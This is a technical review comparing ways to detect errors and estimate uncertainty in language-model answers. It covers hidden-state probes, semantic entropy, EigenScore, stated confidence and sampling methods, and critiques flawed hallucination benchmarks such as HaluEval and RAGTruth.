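A probe that reads the last token of the prompt can estimate how likely the model is to answer a question correctly before the model writes anything. The system can then abstain or search without generating an answer first. But the probe cannot distinguish right from wrong sampled answers to the same question, because the hidden state at that point is the same for all of them.

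A probe meant to read only the prompt's hidden states can easily pick up states from the answer too. This happened in an early version of Ghosh and colleagues' software because the recording code stayed active after the prompt. They fixed the error and added an automatic test for it.

Hidden states read at the end of an answer reflect its wording. Kossen and colleagues trained probes on hidden states from before the answer and from its end, and found that the probes at the end predicted semantic entropy slightly better.

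Methods that read hidden states during the answer differ in which tokens they use. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026) computes an uncertainty for each token from the model's raw output scores, then combines the hidden states of the most uncertain tokens into one input for a classifier. This focuses the classifier on points where the answer could have been different, such as a name or date. *ActMap* (2026) instead summarizes the states at all layers and tokens in a fixed-size map of 96 kilobytes per answer. Probes that score each token can also mark doubtful claims within a long text.

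### What the probe learns to predict

The labels in step 2 need not be about correctness. A researcher can label each question by how much the model's sampled answers disagree, or each answer by whether a given source supports it. These labels often differ for the same answer. Suppose a system retrieves a passage and asks a model where Charles Babbage was born:

| Passage | Ten samples | Answer returned | Correct? | Samples agree? | Passage supports it? |
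|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not give a birthplace | London ten times | London | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wrongly gives Cambridge | Cambridge ten times | Cambridge | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gives London | London six times, Cambridge four | London | Yes | No | Yes |

The labels also require different data. Labelling answers as correct requires an answer key, while measuring disagreement requires only more samples from the model, so any set of questions will do. To label whether a source supports a statement, annotators need the source and must judge what follows from it. Azaria and Mitchell note that summarization researchers often count a statement as a hallucination if it is missing from the article, even when it is true.

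*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trains a probe to sort retrieved evidence into three classes of support before the model answers. Its accuracy ranged from 69% to 91% across thirteen models. Such a probe measures support, so a high score does not rule out a false source.

Zhou and colleagues show that a false statement can raise a model's certainty in a wrong answer. They asked Qwen2.5-7B who the president of the United States was, and it answered "Joe Biden", which was right for its training data but out of date. When they added a sentence claiming that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, the model answered with the invented name, and the raw score of its top first token rose from 30.6 to 45.3. A probe trained to predict the model's certainty should score this answer as reliable, while a probe trained to predict correctness should give it a low score.

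What a probe tracks can also change after training. *Not One Belief* (2026) tested a probe before and after attempts to persuade a model to change its answers. The probe's AUROC for correctness fell from 0.848 to 0.649, while the probe became better at predicting whether the model would keep its answer.

### SAPLMA: a probe for true statements

Azaria and Mitchell's SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations) is an early probe for truth. They assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. For most topics they took a true statement from a table, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and made a false one by substituting a value from another row.

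"The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying" (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) trains a classifier with three hidden layers to predict whether a statement is true from the language model's hidden state at the final token. To discourage the classifier from memorizing topics, Azaria and Mitchell trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama 2 7B, compared with 50% for guessing.

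The network was less sensitive to length than sequence probability was. OPT-6.7B gave the true statement "H2O is water, which is essential for humans" a probability about 400,000 times lower than "Humans don't need water", but the network scored them 0.90 and 0.03. Unusual wording still affected the network, which scored "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" 0.99 and "Kevin Durant is a basketeer" 0.05, although Azaria and Mitchell had labelled both as true.

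Most of these statements came from tables, but a deployed system needs scores for what the model itself writes. Azaria and Mitchell also tested 245 statements generated by OPT-6.7B. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the 20th-layer network classified only 60% correctly. The best layer was now the 28th, whose network reached 71% accuracy after they used some of the generated statements to raise the cut-off to 0.88. The networks had classified about 70% of the statements as true when fewer than half were, perhaps because a model's own false statements are more plausible than ones made by swapping table rows.

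### Semantic entropy probes

Kossen and colleagues train a linear probe to predict semantic entropy, so that a system can estimate it without drawing repeated samples. For each training question they save a hidden state from the greedy answer, then draw ten more answers at temperature 1 and calculate their semantic entropy. They divide the questions into low and high entropy at the cut-off that minimizes

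sum over low group of (H − mean of low group)² + sum over high group of (H − mean of high group)²

where H is the semantic entropy of a question. If five questions have entropies of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 1.6 and 2.0, the best cut-off lies between 0.5 and 1.6. The probe then learns to predict the group from the hidden state. The ten samples are a cost of training only. In use, the probe adds one small calculation to a single answer.

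"Semantic Entropy Probes" describes probes trained to predict semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, instead of correctness. The paper argues that a model's states should represent this disagreement more directly, because disagreement is a property of the model, whereas correctness depends on the outside world and on imperfect grading. In the paper's tests, probes predicted high or low entropy more accurately than other probes predicted correctness. But even a probe that reproduced semantic entropy perfectly would miss errors that the model repeats consistently across samples.

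To test whether the probe responded to uncertainty, the researchers added helpful passages to TriviaQA questions. The accuracy of Llama 2 7B rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated probability of high entropy, which had clustered around 90%, also fell, although its training data included no questions with passages. This is better evidence than accuracy on similar questions alone, but the passages also lengthened the prompts and changed their format, and the probe may have responded partly to those changes.

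### EigenScore: comparing samples by their hidden states

EigenScore, from Chen and colleagues, needs both repeated samples and hidden states, but no labels. It measures how much the states of ten sampled answers differ, without a separate classifier to compare their meanings. For each answer the software takes the state of the last token at the middle layer. It then builds a table, Σ, of how strongly each pair of these vectors varies together, and calculates

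EigenScore = (1/K) × ln det(Σ + αI) = average of ln λᵢ

Here K is the number of samples and I is the identity matrix. The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of Σ + αI, which measure how much the vectors spread in each independent direction. The constant α, set to 0.001, avoids taking the logarithm of zero when two vectors are identical.

Suppose there are two samples, and each one's vector has a variance of 1. If their covariance is 0.99, the eigenvalues before adding α are 1.99 and 0.01, and the EigenScore is −1.91. If their covariance is 0, both eigenvalues are 1 and the score is about 0. A higher score indicates more disagreement between the samples. Unlike semantic entropy, EigenScore doesn't require a judgment about whether two answers mean exactly the same thing.

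If a model repeats the same error in nearly the same words, the vectors are nearly identical and the score is low. Chen and colleagues suspect that extreme values in the model's second-to-last layer cause overconfident answers, so they limit those values to try to reduce this problem. The change improved AUROC by at most 1.8 percentage points across the methods they tried.

### Change across layers and learned prompts

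Several methods from 2026 look at how a token's hidden state develops from layer to layer. Bu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, start from the observation that confident predictions tend to settle in earlier layers. They compare each layer's state with the last layer's by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. An algorithm finds the layer where the curve of similarities bends most sharply. The score for a token is then

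0.5 × (1 − variance of similarity before the bend) + 0.5 × (average rise per layer after it)

The score for an answer is a weighted sum over its tokens. It is called an uncertainty, although higher values indicate confidence. It requires no samples or trained probe.

The second term measures less than intended. Similarity at the last layer is always 1, so the average rise after the bend is (1 − similarity at the bend) divided by the number of layers left. If the bend is at layer 20 of 32 and similarity there is 0.4, the result is 0.6/12, or 0.05, whether the curve then rises smoothly or swings up and down.

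Other methods also use change across layers. *Dual-Side Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) mixes the states of several late layers in random proportions and uses the resulting predictions in place of repeated samples. *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a classifier on three numbers per token, including token entropy, and reports results comparable to using the full hidden states. But elaborate features don't always add much. Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, modelled how each layer follows from the previous one, separately for right and wrong answers. On multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1 8B, this method had an AUROC of 0.8119, compared with 0.8112 for a probe on the raw states.

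In *DUD*, Bu, Xia and colleagues (2026) test how fragile a model's answer is by adding noise to the input, then restoring the original output of one component at one layer and measuring how the answer's probability changes. They do this separately for attention, which moves information between tokens, and for the feed-forward networks, often described as a store of learned facts. For a 32-layer model, this takes 64 runs per answer, plus one clean and one noisy run. Restoring a single component usually lowered the probability further, so they treat the size of the drop as a sign of fragility and train a network on the pattern.

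Mrykhin and Malykh instead change the input, inserting a few trainable vectors among the vectors for the prompt's tokens. They train these vectors together with the probe and keep the language model fixed. Five inserted vectors of 4,096 entries each, plus the probe, give 24,577 trainable parameters. The inserted vectors act like a learned instruction, shifting the hidden states so that a linear probe can more easily separate right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA with Qwen3-8B, AUROC rose from 0.762 to 0.856. Training took about 85 minutes on a graphics processor, far longer than fitting a linear probe to saved states.

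A probe can also score one model's answers using the hidden states of another model that reads them. In tests of this setup, the largest model, Qwen3-32B, was usually the best detector, even for answers from smaller models. An operator could therefore check a closed model's answers by running a probe on an open model that reads them. Some of the probe's accuracy must come from the reading model's knowledge, which complicates the idea that a probe reveals the answering model's knowledge.

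### What else a probe may have learned

A probe may just recognize the kinds of question that the model tends to get right. Kossen and colleagues found that semantic entropy probes on Llama 2 7B had very high AUROCs on BioASQ, a biomedical set, even in early layers. BioASQ contains many yes-or-no questions, which allow few different answers and so tend to have low semantic entropy. They concluded that the probe was probably detecting the question format. A correctness probe can similarly detect answer length instead of correctness.

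The simplest control is to shuffle the training labels, refit the probe and test it against the true labels. If the AUROC stays well above 0.5, something is wrong with the procedure. But the control can't rule out shortcuts such as answer length, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to answer length as well as their link to knowledge. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness* concludes from its shuffled-label test that the probe detects correctness and not spurious structure, but the test can't establish this.

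A more direct test for shortcuts is to train a classifier on the same labels using only the words of the question or answer, without the hidden states. A common version uses TF-IDF, which counts words or short strings of letters and gives more weight to the rarer ones. If this classifier matches the probe, there is no evidence that the hidden states add anything. It did so in most of Ghosh and colleagues' factual tests at the first layer where their probes became informative. Even if the probe does better, a stronger text classifier might match it, because TF-IDF ignores most of a sentence's meaning.

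As a control, researchers can also fit the probe to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer. Prompts for chat models usually end with the same marker, whose embedding is identical for every question, so a probe fitted at that position should score 0.5. Ghosh and colleagues required a result between 0.40 and 0.60 and excluded one combination of model and dataset that scored 0.634. If the probe is instead fitted to the embeddings of the question's own words, the control works more like a text-only classifier.

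*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) used all three controls on a different task, identifying which of ten emotions a text describes:

| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe with shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Probe on embeddings | 54.5% |
| TF-IDF, text only | 54.6% |
| Probe at layer 11 | 63.6% |

Compared only with shuffled labels, layer 11 appears to contribute 53 percentage points. Word counts alone account for 44 of them.

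Bhandari and colleagues try to remove shortcuts from the training data. They add the word "True" or "False" after each answer and train the probe to predict whether that word fits. Right and wrong answers appear equally often with each word, so neither the answer's length nor the added word alone predicts whether the word fits. This makes shortcuts harder to use but doesn't eliminate them, because a probe can still combine length with the added word. If 70% of short answers are right and 70% of long ones are wrong, a probe that predicts that "True" fits short answers and "False" fits long ones will be right 70% of the time.

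Flawed labels can also distort a probe's scores. Bhandari and colleagues' grader checked for approximate matches with the reference answer and marked requests for clarification as wrong. On questions about ambiguous names, a probe trained on such labels could learn to give low scores when a model asks which person the user meant. Ghosh and colleagues had people check 200 of their automatic grades and found five errors, all correct mathematical answers that the grader had rejected because of formatting.

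## Experiments that compare the methods on the same short questions

AUROCs from different papers are hard to compare because the questions, the model, the grader and the share of right answers all differ. A fairer test applies several methods to the same model's answers to the same questions. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 do roughly this, but only two of them include a probe on hidden states.

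### Stated confidence, agreement and a probe on 842 questions

Ghosh and colleagues pre-registered their study. They fixed their hypotheses and pass rules before they had results, so they could not pick a favorable analysis afterwards. They tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on six sets of questions. The three factual sets were PopQA questions about popular entities, PopQA questions about obscure entities, and SimpleQA, which has short questions designed to be difficult for models. The three mathematics sets were grade-school problems from GSM8K, easy problems from MATH, and hard problems from MATH. Each of the 30 combinations of model and question set had 500 questions, 100 of them for testing.

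The 842 questions mentioned earlier are the test questions that had all three kinds of score, and 28% of them were answered correctly. They come from ten of these combinations and from a follow-up run that the researchers had not pre-registered.

| Score | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
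| Agreement among ten samples | 0.070 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

ECE and the Brier score rank the three confidence scores in opposite orders, with the probe between stated confidence and agreement in both. The orders differ because ECE doesn't measure resolution, which is one of the terms in Murphy's formula for the Brier score. The formula's uncertainty term is the same for all three scores, 0.28 × 0.72, or about 0.20. Replacing stated confidence with agreement makes reliability worse by 0.006 but improves resolution by 0.032, so the Brier score improves by about 0.025 even though ECE gets worse.

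Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed close to the average accuracy. In nine of the ten combinations, it never exceeded 50% after calibration, so a system that accepted only answers more likely right than wrong would have accepted none. Agreement among ten samples can take only a few values and is often close to 0 or 1, which probably explains its larger calibration error.

The ECE ranking is also unreliable. In the pre-registered run, which used more questions but not the same ones for each score, the three ECEs were between 0.036 and 0.043, too close to tell apart. This result did not support the researchers' prediction that agreement would be the best calibrated and stated confidence the worst.

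Even a resolution of 0.032 may overstate how informative stated confidence is. The researchers calibrated each score separately for each combination of model and question set. A score that gave every question the average accuracy of its combination would therefore gain some resolution, because the pool mixes easy and hard sets. The correlation between stated confidence and the probe rose from 0.086 before calibration to 0.83 after it, which the researchers attribute mostly to differences in difficulty between combinations. The same effect raises the resolution of the other two scores.

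Like the semantic entropy probes of Kossen and colleagues, this probe was trained to predict disagreement rather than correctness. Its labels recorded whether a question's semantic entropy was above the median for its combination. Such a probe would not normally outperform the samples it is trained to approximate, but this one kept about four-fifths of agreement's resolution with roughly a tenth of the computation. That is a good result for an operator who can't spare the computation for ten answers per question. It does not show how a probe trained on answers marked for correctness would have ranked.

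### What a probe adds to simpler scores

Some of the probe's signal was already present in the wording of the questions. Ghosh and colleagues fitted probes at 21 depths in each model and recorded the first depth at which AUROC reached 0.65 and stayed there at the next. For factual questions this came very early, in most cases at the first or second layer. At that depth, a TF-IDF classifier that saw only the question's words matched or beat the probe in nine of the eleven factual combinations with valid probes. On obscure PopQA questions with the 7-billion-parameter chat model, the text classifier had an AUROC of 0.788 and the probe 0.697. (These AUROCs measure how well each classifier predicts disagreement, not errors.)

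Probes on deeper layers did better. At its best depth, the probe beat the text classifier in all eleven combinations, by 0.04 to 0.13 AUROC. Some of that margin comes from selection, because the researchers chose the best of 21 depths using the same questions they used to measure the margin. On factual questions, the hidden states probably do add information beyond the text, but much less than one would infer from a peak AUROC of about 0.9 alone.

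On GSM8K, the probes reached only 0.68 to 0.75, but the text classifier reached just 0.50 to 0.63, so more of the probes' signal must have come from the model's processing of the problem than it did on facts. The signal also appeared later, 30% to 60% of the way through the layers. Ghosh and colleagues had predicted that probes would become informative earlier for facts than for reasoning. Their pre-registered test supported the prediction, though they judged the result fragile, and a finer follow-up test supported it more clearly. Since word counts explain so much of the early signal on facts, this difference in timing is weak evidence about when a model retrieves facts.

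*Before the First Token* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) compared probes trained on correctness with confidence computed from the output probabilities. It used 500 TriviaQA questions and seven models, from the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B. The probes read the hidden state before the first token of the answer and had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.66. In all four models with more than 410 million parameters, confidence computed from the output probabilities detected errors better than the probe.

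The size of that advantage is uncertain because the paper's text and results table disagree. The text gives the largest gap, for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, as 0.157, but the AUROCs in the table differ by 0.101. A second gap is 0.087 in the text and 0.081 when calculated from the table. Both discrepancies remain in a revised version of the paper. The smaller figures are safer because they follow from the listed results, but both sets of figures favor the output probabilities.

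Roy and colleagues therefore recommend probes for their timing, not their accuracy, and say that output confidence cannot provide a warning before the first token. That claim is too strong, because the forward pass that produces the probe's hidden state also produces the first token's probabilities. These are less informative than the probability of a complete answer, but they require no extra computation and would be the natural baseline for an early warning. Steering the model along the probe's direction corrected none of the errors.

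### Stated confidence depends on how one asks

Ghosh and colleagues asked the model for its confidence in three ways. They asked for a whole number from 0 to 100 in one prompt and for one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", in another. In the third, they let the model answer or pass, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass. If all three methods measured the same underlying confidence, they should have ranked the questions similarly. The researchers required a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between each pair.

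| Pair of formats | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.126 |
| Number and answer-or-pass | −0.069 |
| Label and answer-or-pass | 0.247 |

Of the stated confidences, 87% were 90% or higher, and so little variation limits any correlation. Under the scoring rule, a model that is right with probability p expects p − 2(1 − p) points from answering, so it should answer whenever p is above two-thirds. Yet the models passed 26.8% of the time after stating at least 90% confidence. Either they overstated their confidence or they did not follow the scoring rule. An operator can't assume that a threshold chosen for one prompt will work with another.

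Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, studied the same weakness in 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They compared the confidence each model stated, on a scale from 0 to 10, with what they call internal confidence. On eight multiple-choice tasks, internal confidence is the probability of the chosen option. On two tasks with free answers, lower semantic entropy counts as higher internal confidence. The term is misleading here because they did not read hidden states.

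The correlation between the two measures across individual questions was 0.135, averaged over models, tasks and prompts. Averaging each measure within each combination of model, task and prompt, and then correlating the averages, gives 0.483. The higher figure mostly reflects chat models scoring high on both measures, so it doesn't help a system that has to decide about one answer at a time.

Instruction-tuned models had a slightly higher correlation with semantic entropy than base models (0.172 against 0.118, a difference that could be due to chance), but the ECE of their stated confidence was clearly worse (0.287 against 0.191). The correlation depended more on the type of question. Across ten instruction-tuned models, it averaged about 0.41 on TriviaQA and about 0.08 on CoQA, where questions refer back to a passage and an earlier conversation.

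Zhang and colleagues attribute much of this to the narrow range of the stated numbers. If a model rates every answer 9 or 10, the ratings can't show differences between questions that its probabilities may show. A wider range preserves more of the ranking, but it doesn't ensure that an answer rated 8 has an 80% chance of being correct.

The tone of the prompt can also affect stated confidence. In tests on three models, putting praise, criticism or an irrelevant remark before the question raised it. Praise raised it from 8.43 to 8.81 and lowered its correlation with the answer's probability from 0.266 to 0.130. Telling the model to report its actual output probabilities made no significant difference.

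Stated confidence can still carry some information. When Zhang and colleagues drew 16 answers per question from GPT-4.1-nano, a small commercial model, a majority vote was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting each vote by the model's stated confidence raised this to 78.3%. However, asking for the score also changed the prompt, which may account for part of the gain.

### One answer or several

On small models, the probability of a single answer is hard to outperform. Hobelsberger and colleagues compared four methods on Llama 3.2 3B, using yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0), trivia and grade-school mathematics. They did not test a probe, and they report results for agreement on only two of the question sets. The table gives AUROCs.

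| Score | BoolQ | SQuAD 2.0 | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one answer | 0.646 | 0.573 | 0.700 | 0.548 |
| Stated confidence, five answers | 0.636 | 0.746 | 0.690 | 0.736 |
| Agreement, five answers | – | 0.758 | 0.793 | – |
| Sequence probability | 0.673 | 0.836 | 0.841 | 0.838 |
| CoCoA, ten further answers | 0.687 | 0.844 | 0.841 | 0.786 |

Hobelsberger and colleagues conclude that CoCoA is the most reliable method overall. The calibration results support this on reading comprehension and mathematics, where CoCoA had the lowest ECE. For ranking answers, however, ten extra samples improved on sequence probability by at most 0.014 on any dataset. An operator who has token probabilities and marked answers for calibration would gain little from the extra samples.

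The comparison with stated confidence is less controlled because the methods scored partly different answers. Asking the model for a confidence score along with its answer changed what it answered. On TriviaQA, it was right 50% of the time when it also had to state its confidence and 61% of the time when it didn't.

Sampling helps more when token probabilities are unavailable. Wang and Zhang tested 24 text-only methods on two Qwen3 models, the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2, and OpenAI's commercial GPT-5-mini. They used 500 questions from each of four datasets, and every model reasoned before answering. Averaged over the three datasets with free-form answers, the model's stated confidence alone had an AUROC of 0.722. Repeating the request five times and averaging the stated confidence of answers with the same meaning raised the AUROC to 0.808, compared with 0.761 for semantic entropy.

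Methods that made the model compare candidate answers did better still. In the divided confidence version, the percentages for the candidates and "None of the above" must add up to 100. Its AUROC was 0.771 with one reply, slightly better than semantic entropy with five samples, and 0.825 with five replies. SteerConf had the best average, 0.826. It asks the question under prompts that encourage more or less caution, and gives a higher score when the answers and confidence scores stay the same.

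Methods that compare alternative answers had an even larger advantage on multiple-choice questions. On TruthfulQA, a method that has the model justify every option before judging them scored 0.858, while semantic entropy scored 0.692. Semantic entropy's low score is consistent with the earlier evidence that errors on TruthfulQA tend to persist across prompts.

### Why the rankings differ

Model size, or something associated with it, can reverse the ranking of two methods. The averages below cover Wang and Zhang's three question sets with free-form answers.

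| AUROC | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain stated confidence, one reply | 0.728 | 0.665 | 0.726 | 0.766 |
| Divided confidence, one reply | 0.765 | 0.750 | 0.754 | 0.817 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.769 | 0.779 | 0.779 | 0.717 |
| Divided confidence, five replies | 0.826 | 0.829 | 0.837 | 0.809 |

Semantic entropy does better than a single statement of confidence for the first three models but clearly worse for GPT-5-mini. Sampling four more replies from GPT-5-mini also did not improve the divided-confidence method on average. Wang and Zhang suggest that GPT-5-mini varies its wording more, which would interfere with methods that compare texts. Semantic entropy is supposed to ignore wording, so if this explains its result, the entailment classifier must be failing. Alternatively, a stronger model may repeat more of its remaining errors,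 as Tan and colleagues found for open models. Wang and Zhang's experiment does not separate the two explanations.

Probes depend far more than the other scores on the number of answers marked right or wrong, because sequence probability and semantic entropy can rank answers without any. Roy and colleagues had at most 500 marked answers per model. Pythia-160M got only 9% of the questions right, so its probe had about 45 right answers from which to learn a direction among hundreds of dimensions. Their data can't distinguish a missing signal from too few examples, though they conclude that models this small hold no reliable signal and that nobody should monitor them with probes. The ordinary linear probe that Mrykhin and Malykh tested on TriviaQA reached 0.762 with Qwen3-8B, while Roy and colleagues' probe reached 0.630 with Qwen2.5-7B. Differences in token position and model may also explain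 some of that gap. None of the five studies varied the number of marked answers to find how many a probe needs to outperform sequence probability.

Whether a probe looks useful can depend on the baseline. In the 842-question comparison, the probe was well ahead of stated confidence, the weakest of the three scores. If the study had used only that baseline, its results would have appeared to support using hidden states. Neither Ghosh and colleagues nor Hobelsberger and colleagues compared a probe with sequence probability, which was the strongest low-compute score on Llama 3.2 3B and beat the probes in Roy and colleagues' larger models. A convincing study of probes on short questions would have to show that the probe outperforms both sequence probability and a text classifier on the same answers.

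### From small open models to current ones

These comparisons tested probes only on models of at most 7 billion parameters, and the results cannot simply be extrapolated to larger models. Roy and colleagues' two largest models had nearly the same number of parameters, but the probe's AUROC fell as Qwen2.5-7B wrote its answer and stayed flat for Pythia-6.9B. The models differ in design, training data and post-training, and the experiment does not show which of these was responsible. Only the developers of closed frontier models can test probes on them.

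The evidence on text-only methods covers models a little closer to the best systems of late 2026, but GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, is still well behind them. Hobelsberger and colleagues expected their main patterns, including overconfident statements and gains from consistency, to hold for larger models. GPT-5-mini's results only partly support this. On HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, plain stated confidence from DeepSeek-V3.2 had an ECE of 0.318 with 56% of answers right. GPT-5-mini had an ECE of 0.118 with 62% right, so higher accuracy alone can't explain its better calibration.

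The weaknesses of ECE and agreement scores described above come from how they are calculated, so they apply to models of any size. The AUROCs and the ranking of the methods may not hold for other models, because they varied even among the four that Wang and Zhang tested.

Strong models also make these benchmarks less informative. GPT-5-mini answered about 95% of the CoQA questions correctly, so only about 25 of its 500 answers were wrong. Its AUROC for divided confidence was 0.803 with one reply and 0.727 with five, but with so few errors the difference could easily be due to chance. An operator choosing a score for a current model needs questions, preferably from the system's own traffic, that are hard enough to produce a few hundred wrong answers.

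## Tests on new data and checks for flawed benchmarks

A probe's measured accuracy depends on how researchers collected and labelled its training and test answers. If a benchmark contains clues to its labels, or if users ask different kinds of questions from those in the benchmark, the probe can be much less accurate in use than in testing.

### When the prompt contains the answer

Suppose a benchmark prompt contains the question "Where was Charles Babbage born?" and the reference answer, "London". The detector has to judge a supplied response, which is "London" in one copy of the question and "Cambridge" in another. A program can label both copies correctly by checking whether the response matches the answer in the prompt, without using any information about Babbage or the model. This would be useless in practice, because a system that already had the reference answer would not need a detector.

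Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) report this flaw in four of the six datasets they used for *PARALLAX*, a comparison of 22 detection methods. They ran every method on Llama 3.3 70B, and four of them on eleven other open models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. As a control, they scored responses by text similarity alone, without using anything from inside the model. On HaluEval, a widely used hallucination benchmark, the control had an AUROC of 0.98.

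The paper's own probe, DRIFT, reads the hidden states of four upper layers and the changes between them. It scored 0.96 on HaluEval, slightly below the control. In a repeat of the test with responses the model had written itself, DRIFT scored 0.62. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B on HaluEval and on three datasets where text similarity works less well or does not apply. SAPLMA here is a linear probe on the last token's hidden state at one layer.

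| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity (control) | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| EigenScore | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| P(True) | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Average token log probability | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
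| Variance of hidden activations | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

On HaluBench, both supervised probes clearly beat the text-similarity control, each averaging an AUROC of 0.879 across all twelve models. Their advantage on TruthfulQA was small. SAPLMA beat the control by 0.06 and DRIFT beat it by 0.04, and DRIFT's margin is below the 0.05 that Hussain and Kantarcioglu require elsewhere before they credit a method with using the model's internals. Model size mattered more on TruthfulQA, where SAPLMA's AUROC ranged from 0.634 on Gemma 3 4B to 0.874 on Qwen2.5-72B, so probes can work well on models far larger than the 7-billion-parameter ones in the earlier comparisons. DRIFT's use of changes between layers added nothing, since a probe on the same four layers without those changes averaged 0.718 on TruthfulQA, against 0.669 for DRIFT.

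Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that most other methods, including the label-free ones, perform near chance. This is too strong for HaluBench, where two label-free methods reached 0.67. On TruthfulQA, the design of the test may partly explain the low scores. Semantic entropy is computed from the model's own samples, but the labels apply to responses supplied by the benchmark. If each question appears once with a right response and once with a wrong one, semantic entropy gives both the same score, and its AUROC must be about 0.5. The comparison used 1,634 TruthfulQA items, exactly twice the benchmark's 817 questions, which suggests that the items were paired in this way. A low score on such a test is not evidence that semantic entropy fails on answers the model writes itself.

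### Two opposite results on RAGTruth

RAGTruth contains nearly 18,000 responses that six models wrote from retrieved passages. Human annotators marked the words that the passages did not support, so a hallucination here is an unsupported statement, whether or not it is true.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on this dataset, and they treat 0.57 as a ceiling. Their own results table contradicts this, listing 0.78 for the variance of hidden activations and 0.39 for another method, PRISM. On TruthfulQA, however, the variance score had an AUROC of 0.27, well below chance, because the model repeats popular myths with little variation. An operator would therefore need marked answers to learn whether high variance suggests a correct or an incorrect answer.

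Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, obtained AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894 on the same benchmark. An observer model that did not write the response processes the passages, the question and the finished response in one pass, without generating text. The method averages the observer's hidden states over the response tokens at a middle layer, puts every entry on a common scale, and keeps the 512 directions in which the training vectors vary most. A linear probe then estimates the probability that the response contains an unsupported statement.

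| | PARALLAX | Grounding probes |
|---|---|---|
| Training responses from RAGTruth | 400 | 15,090 |
| Inputs to the probe | 49,164 (DRIFT) | 512 |
| Hidden states read by the linear probe | last token (SAPLMA) | average over the response |
| Precision of the model's weights | 4 bits | 16 bits |
| Models read | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 3B, 7B and 14B; Llama 3.1 8B |
| AUROC | 0.46–0.47 | 0.879–0.894 |

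The number of training examples probably matters a great deal. Rathmayr and colleagues found that even with 15,090 examples, a probe on the full hidden state memorized its training data and scored only 0.786 to 0.851 on the test set. Either keeping 512 directions or penalizing large weights more heavily fixed this. DRIFT had nearly a hundred times as many inputs as their final probe and about one-fortieth as many training examples.

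Performance also depends on which tokens' internal states are used. Rathmayr and colleagues label a whole response as unsupported if annotators marked any part of it. The unsupported phrase can be anywhere, so an average over the response always includes it, while a state near the end is useful only if it retains information about that phrase. In cross-validation on 5,000 responses, averaging gave AUROCs of 0.733 to 0.803, compared with 0.632 to 0.703 for the second-last token. The last token of the prompt gave only 0.522 to 0.524.

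Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe RAGTruth as a case in which detectors have no answer text to exploit, but the near-chance results on it may have another explanation. If their methods read only the prompt, such results were inevitable, because RAGTruth pairs each prompt with responses from six models and a prompt-only method would give all six the same score.

Numeric precision is a weaker explanation. AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16 when Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally fitted a probe at one precision and tested it at another. PARALLAX used 4-bit weights for all its models, so it should not have had this mismatch, though the low precision may also have hurt performance. An operator who compresses a model after fitting a probe should refit the probe.

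The difference also cannot be explained simply by whose hidden states the probes read. None of PARALLAX's twelve models wrote RAGTruth's responses, so all of them were observers, reading text they had not written. If Hussain and Kantarcioglu judged the original responses, they also used observer models. If their models wrote new responses, RAGTruth's human labels did not apply to those responses. The two papers do not isolate a single cause, but the later result rules out 0.57 as a general ceiling.

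The grounding probe's reported figures somewhat overstate its performance. The same annotation rules produced its training and test labels. The share of responses with unsupported content also varies widely among the six models that wrote them, from 9.3% for GPT-4 to 55.8% for Mistral 7B, so a probe can score higher by recognizing a weaker model's style. The best probe's AUROC is 0.894 on the pooled responses, but it falls to 0.857 when calculated separately for each model and then averaged. For GPT-4's responses it is 0.811. Response length explains little of the probe's performance, since comparing only responses of similar length lowers the pooled AUROC to 0.881.

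Much of the task can also be done without hidden states. LettuceDetect, a classifier that Kovács and Recski trained to mark unsupported words from the text alone, scored 0.864 on the same responses, 0.030 below the best probe. Averaging the outputs of the two raised the result to 0.924, so each detects some errors that the other misses, and an operator who checks answers against documents has good reason to run both.

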